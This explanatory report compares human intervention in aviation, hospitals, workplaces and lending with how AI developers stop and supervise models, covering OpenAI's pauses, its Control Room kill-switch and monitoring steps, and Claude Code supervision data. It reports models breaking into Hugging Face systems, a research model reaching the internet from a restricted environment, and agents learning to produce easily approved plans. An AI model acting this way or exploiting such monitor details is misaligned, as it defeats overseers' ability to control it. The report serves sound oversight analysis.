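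Blajev and Curtis recommend "no-fault" go-around policies, under which a pilot faces no penalty for going around. IATA's *Examining Unstable Approaches* (2022), from the airlines' trade association, also calls for management support and non-punitive reporting. These policies are sensible, since even a few reprimands could make other pilots hesitate. But the survey suggests they would not raise compliance much, because most pilots already believe they can go around without punishment. The survey did not compare airlines before and after they adopted such a policy, so it cannot show the size of the effect.

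Other people in the cockpit may matter more. Among pilots who described a go-around, 56% recalled someone prompting the crew to go around, compared with 13% of those who described continuing. Blajev and Curtis say that on every flight, the pilot who is not making the decision should announce whether the approach is stable. If it is unstable, that pilot should repeat the warning and eventually call for a go-around. Because the announcement is compulsory, a junior pilot does not have to decide whether to challenge a captain. Blajev and Curtis think automatic warnings could be the most effective remedy.

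Managers often did not know how widely pilots ignored the go-around policy. Only 27% of the 128 managers surveyed estimated how often pilots across the industry complied, and their average estimate was 20%. Many airlines' monitoring systems also report an approach only if it breaks more than one limit, although the written policy requires a go-around for one, so pilots may reasonably conclude that nobody minds if they break only one.

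One airline tried closer management between June 2013 and May 2015. It set compliance targets and investigated every unstable approach that continued to a landing, according to ICAO's slide deck *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*. Blajev and Curtis also heard off the record that a couple of airlines had compliance rates near 100%. If that is true, pilots can follow the policy, but the rates do not show which measures persuaded them.

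### When stopping adds danger

Blajev and Curtis suggest that going around could prevent 54% of all accidents. They seem to have multiplied the share of accidents that happen during approach and landing (65%) by the share of runway excursions, in which an aircraft leaves the runway, that a go-around could have prevented (83%). But runway excursions are only about a third of accidents, so preventing 83% of them would prevent about 27% of all accidents. Blajev and Curtis also cite an analysis that puts the preventable share of all approach and landing accidents above 80%, which would support the higher figure, though they admit that such studies are somewhat subjective.

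Going around has its own risks. A short-haul pilot may do it only once or twice a year, and crews report that one in ten go-arounds has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits. The manoeuvre can also bring an aircraft into conflict with other traffic.

In 100,000 approaches, about 3,500 would be unstable, and pilots would continue about 3,400 of them. Flight data in the report show about 290 go-arounds for all reasons per 100,000 approaches. If pilots went around on every unstable approach, go-arounds would be almost 13 times as common. If one in ten were still potentially hazardous, that would add about 340 potentially hazardous go-arounds, though more practice might reduce that share. Blajev and Curtis therefore want airlines to remove limits that catch very low-risk approaches, so that pilots go around only when landing would be more dangerous.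 They also expect pilots to take the remaining limits more seriously.

### NASA's reporting system

Some employers and regulators protect people who report mistakes after they happen. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others send NASA confidential reports about hazards and errors, and NASA removes identifying details before sharing what it learns. NASA is well suited to receive these reports because it does not regulate pilots and cannot punish them.

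Filing a report can spare someone a fine or a suspended licence, although the FAA can still find that they broke a rule. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the person must have reported it within ten days of committing it or learning about it. They must also have had no other violation in the previous five years. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or cases that reveal a lack of competence.

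Because of these limits, the system does not protect everyone who files a form. The reports help investigators find hazards, but investigators can't use them to measure how common a hazard is, because reporting is voluntary. Twice as many reports about a confusing runway sign could mean that people are making twice as many mistakes or that they are more willing to admit them.

A lender could use a similar system for reviewers who realise they have accepted a wrong decision. Overrides would need different terms, because reviewers make them deliberately, even when the mistake is unintentional. The system should protect a reviewer who honestly reversed a correct decision and recorded a sensible reason, but not one who approved a loan for a friend.

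### Good-catch awards and injury bonuses

Hospitals give "good catch" awards to staff who report an error or hazard before it harms a patient, such as a nurse who notices the wrong drug in a syringe. The awards usually go to people who interrupt a colleague's work, but they could also go to a doctor who spots bad advice from software. In a pilot at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, reports of potential errors rose more than tenfold.

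More reports are useful only if the hospital acts on them. An increase does not show that fewer patients were harmed, and some reports may describe trivial problems that nobody bothered to report before. An award for the most reports would encourage trivial ones, much as a bonus for every override encourages needless overrides. A hospital could instead recognise a few reports that led to a useful change, including some where the suspected error turned out to be harmless.

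Bonuses for low injury counts give workers a reason not to report injuries. Suppose each member of a 20-person building crew gets £200 if nobody reports an injury that month. A worker who reports a sprained wrist loses £200 and costs the other 19 people £3,800 between them. Sprains are easier to hide than broken legs, so the employer loses its warnings about minor hazards first. The bonus may also make people work more carefully, so a lower injury count could reflect either greater care or unreported injuries. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2012 that little research had tested how such schemes affect reporting, although experts thought they could discourage it.

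The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety in the United States, has changed its position on these bonuses. In 2012 it warned that they could be unlawful discrimination against workers who report injuries. A 2016 rule explicitly prohibited retaliation for reporting an injury, and OSHA said at the time that withholding a bonus because of a report could violate the rule.

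In October 2018 OSHA relaxed its interpretation of the prohibition but did not remove it. Employers may reward low injury rates as long as the rewards do not discourage reporting. OSHA suggests that employers balance these rewards by also rewarding workers who identify hazards, training workers on their right to report, and checking whether they feel able to report. When the bonus is large, telling workers that the company welcomes reports may not be enough.

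A lender would create the same problem if it rewarded a team for a month without stops or reported software faults. It could safely reward the team for fewer errors only if it found those errors through audits that did not depend on what the team chose to report.

### Using these methods with automated decisions

The andon cord is probably the easiest of these methods to adapt. The lender could let an officer hold a doubtful refusal while a senior colleague reviews it. If officers held 300 refusals a month and each review took five minutes, the colleague would spend 25 hours on them. At £40 an hour, that is £1,000, the cost of one wrong decision. If several officers asked about the same kind of payslip, the colleague could stop the software from deciding any application that included one.

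The EDPS recommends that operators be able to halt a system without reprisal. This would help here, but officers would also need a colleague who answers quickly, because they will soon stop asking if replies take two days.

Some systems act too fast for a person to stop them in time. At Knight Capital, the router would have made almost 90,000 trades if a supervisor had taken one minute to respond. Such a system needs an automatic limit that stops it before a person has to act. People can then decide whether to restart it, and they will need protection from blame if they keep it off and the alarm turns out to be false.

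Other systems are dangerous to stop. The water utility's crews disliked leaving a job once they had dug a hole, because someone could fall in. If a benefits agency halted all its software, people might go without money for food. It could instead suspend only the decisions that cut or refuse payments and let existing payments continue, at the risk of overpaying some people. It should make that choice in advance, since staff who discover a fault may not have time to work out which parts are safe to stop.

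None of these methods helps a reviewer who sees nothing wrong. A car worker can often see that a part does not fit, but a loan officer may have no sign that a refused applicant would have repaid. Most of the pilots who continued their approaches had permission to stop but did not think they needed to. If the lender's reviewers miss planted errors without expressing any doubt, promising not to punish them will not help them catch more, though better information in the file might.

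## How do AI developers record and support human intervention?

AI developers have published a fair amount about how quickly they can stop their own models and how often people interrupt them, but much less about whether those interventions were right. Two of the fullest accounts come from OpenAI, which paused parts of its work at least three times in 2026, and from Anthropic, which has studied how people supervise its coding agent. (An AI agent is software that uses a model to carry out a task in many steps, for example by running programs and searching the web.)

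### OpenAI's pauses and reviews

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages: research, use by OpenAI's staff, and public release. OpenAI reviews a model before it moves to the next stage. This is safer than relying on someone to object, because a model stays at its current stage until the review is complete.

OpenAI wants similar checks during training. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Ideally, these documents would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that industries such as aviation and nuclear power use. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and doubts that safety cases for AI can yet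 be as rigorous as those in such industries.

The three pauses had different causes:

| When | What OpenAI paused | Why |
|---|---|---|
| By July 2026 | Staff access to a model built for long tasks | It failed in new ways that earlier tests had not caught |
| August 2026 (announced) | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | A security breach by its models, and signs that a new model might be dangerously good at hacking |
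| Late September to 1 October 2026 | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | On 20 September, a research model reached the internet from a restricted environment |

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the first pause. The second pause followed an incident in which models under evaluation broke into some systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had already made part of that decision in its policy. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the policy committed the company to pausing development if a model reached a "Critical" level of risk. With such a commitment, nobody has to argue for a delay from scratch when a valuable project is under way.

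OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the new security work. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after the two-week pause ended. Monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

### A fast stop still needs a decision

OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*, which describes the central system that does this. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains the steps:

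1. A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model in training. Depending on the risk, it alerts staff or pauses the job itself.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
3. The next time the job asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
4. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses the request.

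The delay of up to 35 seconds happens because the software stores permissions briefly before checking them again. OpenAI is trying to remove it. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software rejects all requests from the jobs it covers until the service returns. This default is sensible for research, where a needless stop mainly wastes time and money, but it would be dangerous for emergency cooling at a nuclear power station.

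The 35 seconds start only after a person or the monitoring system has decided to stop the job, so the full response can take much longer. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that in the incident on 20 September, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. An automatic shutdown then failed, and nobody ended the run by hand until two and a half hours later.

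If the person who acknowledged the alert had immediately ordered a 35-second stop, the run would have ended less than 19 minutes after the problem began. If nobody had given the order for two and a half hours, the faster switch would have made almost no difference. The person may have assumed the automatic shutdown had worked, may have wanted to investigate first, or may have lacked the authority to act. Each explanation needs a different remedy. A screen that confirms whether a job has stopped would help with the first but not the third.

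OpenAI's safety case for the run had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The monitoring did detect such an attempt. A safety case also needs evidence that detection leads to a stop. OpenAI stopped the affected run before deciding on the wider pause.

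OpenAI already had a rule for when to pause an activity, described in its August announcement. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the September alert was of this kind, the run continued for about two hours past the deadline.

The rule is still good because it puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. Under the earlier formula for stops, even a small chance of real danger justifies pausing when a needless pause would do far less harm than a necessary one would prevent.

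### How often people interrupt coding agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervise Claude Code, an agent that writes and edits software. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users can turn on full auto-approve, which lets it act without asking, and they can interrupt it at any time.

Experienced users do both more often:

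| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approve | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns in which the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

A turn runs from when Claude Code starts working to when it stops, and half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds. According to Anthropic, people change how they supervise the agent as they gain experience. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

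A hypothetical example shows how this could happen, and also why more interruptions need not mean better supervision. Suppose an agent attempts ten harmful steps over a day's work:

| | User approves each step | User auto-approves |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful steps refused at the prompt | 6 | 0 |
| Harmful steps interrupted | 1 | 5 |
| Harmful steps missed | 3 | 5 |

The second user interrupts five times as often but catches fewer harmful steps. An interruption may also come after the agent has started doing damage, whereas refusing permission prevents the step.

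The growth of auto-approve probably does not explain the whole increase. If interruption rates within each kind of session had stayed the same, and turns were spread evenly across sessions, users would have to interrupt about 1% of turns when approving each step and 21% when auto-approving to account for the increase. Such a large gap seems unlikely. Anthropic mentions that experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction, or notice trouble more quickly.

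The experienced users are also unusual. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them the following February, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who disliked the agent or had bad experiences with it may have stopped using it long before reaching that number. Comparing beginners with those who stayed may therefore exaggerate how much any one person changes.

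### What interruption logs leave out

Many interruptions are unrelated to dangerous mistakes. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some people stopped it because they already had enough help (7%) or wanted to take the next step themselves (7%). Claude classified these reasons, and Anthropic could not check the conversations by hand because of its privacy rules.

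The logs also do not show how many mistakes users let through, so an interruption count has the same weakness as an override rate. To estimate a catch rate, someone would have to examine turns that nobody interrupted or plant errors in the agent's work.

Anthropic's figures for its own staff show why intervention counts are hard to interpret. Between August and December 2025, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. This is encouraging, because there were probably fewer mistakes to correct. But Claude also judged which tasks had succeeded, and reviewers would have intervened less often too if they had become less attentive.

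The agent can also stop itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. About a third of its stops offered the user a choice between approaches. Stopping to ask makes supervision easier because the agent waits for an answer and the user does not have to notice a problem. However, an agent will not ask when it is confidently wrong, and Anthropic cautions that Claude may also ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments.

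### The argument that agents wear out their overseers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing current agents damages the skills people need to supervise them.

They argue that someone using an agent must finish a task while also checking the agent's plans, tools and results, which arrive faster than anyone can read them. People therefore use shortcuts. Experienced programmers may treat the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests.

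The agent does work that would have kept the user's skills fresh. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that if a developer trains an agent on approvals from tired users, the agent may learn to produce confident, simple plans that are easy to approve, which would make careful review even less likely.

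The evidence for fatigue is stronger than the evidence for lasting loss of skill. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention. Mitchell and colleagues base their concern about skill loss on research on other kinds of automation, programmers' accounts of their experience and a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI. This evidence makes the concern plausible, but it does not measure whether people who supervise agents for months get worse at catching the agents' errors. A developer could test this by giving the same people equally difficult planted errors at the start and six months later.

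Some of the remedies they propose are features of the software, and others are up to the employer:

| Measure | Who would introduce it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Users record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation | Developer | Keeps the recommendation from shaping their judgement |
| The agent asks for approval only where the decision needs a person | Developer | Saves attention for important decisions |
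| Users review a finished unit of work as one set of changes | Developer | Lets them judge related actions together |
| Planted errors in the agent's output | Developer or employer | Shows when someone needs a break or retraining |
| Regular work without AI | Employer | Keeps skills in use |
| Breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks | Employer | Limits fatigue |
| Reviewers who do not benefit from approving the output | Employer | Removes a reason to let mistakes through |
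| No targets for volume, and rewards for good oversight | Employer | Makes careful review worth the reviewer's time |

The last measure is hard to combine with another part of their advice. They suggest monitoring how long people spend on reviews, how often they disagree with the agent and whether they ask for more evidence when the stakes rise. But they warn that this is workplace surveillance, that employers could misuse it to evaluate staff, and that people may change their behaviour to suit the metrics. An employer has to evaluate oversight somehow in order to reward it, and audited decisions would be a better basis than review times.

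Mitchell and colleagues dispute the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions and needs someone to follow a plan as it unfolds. They also think agents are changing too quickly for people to keep up. The comparison with search engines is weak, but Anthropic's data suggest that users do adapt how they supervise agents. Those data cannot show whether the adaptation preserves users' skill.

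Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and records would help, but these would not solve the problem alone. An explanation can be wrong, and it is useful only to a reviewer with the attention and knowledge to question it. Better interfaces also don't relieve reviewers' fatigue.

### Supervising by exception

Supervising by exception means letting an agent do routine work and involving a person only when an action is risky or something seems wrong. Anthropic argues that laws should not require people to approve every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. It thinks the test should be whether people can monitor the agent and intervene effectively. Anthropic makes a coding agent, so it has a commercial interest in avoiding such a requirement, but the argument has merit.

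In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and eight are irreversible. Approving all 1,000 at ten seconds each would take almost three hours, and few people would stay attentive throughout. Reviewing only the eight irreversible actions, at two minutes each, would take 16 minutes.

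Users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to *The human in the loop illusion* in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber. Many of those actions were surely harmless, so the users were not necessarily careless, but most prompts interrupted them without changing anything. The programmer Simon Willison thinks that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not produce safe behaviour. He prefers Anthropic's auto mode, a safer alternative to switching off all permission prompts.

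Supervising by exception works only if someone or something recognises the exception. Most pilots who continued an unstable approach had permission to abandon it but did not think it was dangerous enough to do so. An agent's user could make the same mistake, especially if the agent reports no problems. A reversible action can also do lasting harm if nobody discovers it in time to reverse it.

An agent's work is easier to check in software, where people can test code before they release it. Anthropic notes that checking may take considerable effort in medicine or law. People also seem to supervise agents less on harder tasks. Some form of human involvement appeared in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, since Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

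Mitchell and colleagues agree with Anthropic that people should not have to approve everything. They differ more over what users need to intervene well. Anthropic emphasises a clear view of the agent's work and simple ways to redirect it, while Mitchell and colleagues also want protected time, practice and rest. Without these additional measures, supervision by exception may save reviewers' attention at first but allow their expertise to decline over time.

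### Microsoft's rule on shutdown

Microsoft has proposed a code of conduct that would require its models to accept shutdown. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft, published in September, ranks human control above a model's capability, its autonomy and finishing a task. The code would also require models to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

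In October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make a mistake or be compromised. According to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (2026), he wants an authorised person to be able to stop a model at any point during a task.

Microsoft's draft code calls for models that do not resist being stopped, while OpenAI's Control Room cuts off a model's output whether or not the model cooperates. A company should want both, because training may not work perfectly and a switch can fail, as OpenAI's did in September. Neither makes the authorised person more likely to decide to use the switch.

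### Quality, rewards and speaking up

Neither Anthropic's study nor OpenAI's August announcement reports a catch rate, a wrong-override rate or any other measure of whether people intervened in the right cases. Neither mentions rewarding staff for stopping a run. These are only two documents. Other developers may publish such figures, and Anthropic and OpenAI may collect them without publishing them.

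The timeline of the September incident is closer to what outsiders need because it lists the alert, the acknowledgement and the stop separately. But one incident cannot show how the system usually performs. OpenAI could publish how many of its most serious alerts led to a pause within 30 minutes, how many of those pauses proved unnecessary, and how quickly staff stopped a run in unannounced drills. It would need to report the unnecessary pauses without treating them as failures, since a rule that requires staff to stop work whenever they cannot rule out danger will produce many of them.

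Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that any OpenAI employee may flag suspected misbehaviour by a model. The company then aims to disclose straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, while complex cases take longer. Employees who think an incident should be disclosed, but are overruled, can take the matter to senior leaders. This lets staff object after an incident, which is different from having the authority to stop a run.

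Staff also have to believe that objecting is safe. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

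Neither account contains evidence that settles whether staff became less willing to intervene. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, employees who are unsure what they are allowed to disclose may keep quiet to be safe. Protection from reprisal works better when people know its limits beforehand, as they do with NASA's reporting system. OpenAI could reduce this uncertainty by writing down what safety staff may tell an outside evaluator and whom they can ask for a quick answer when they are unsure.
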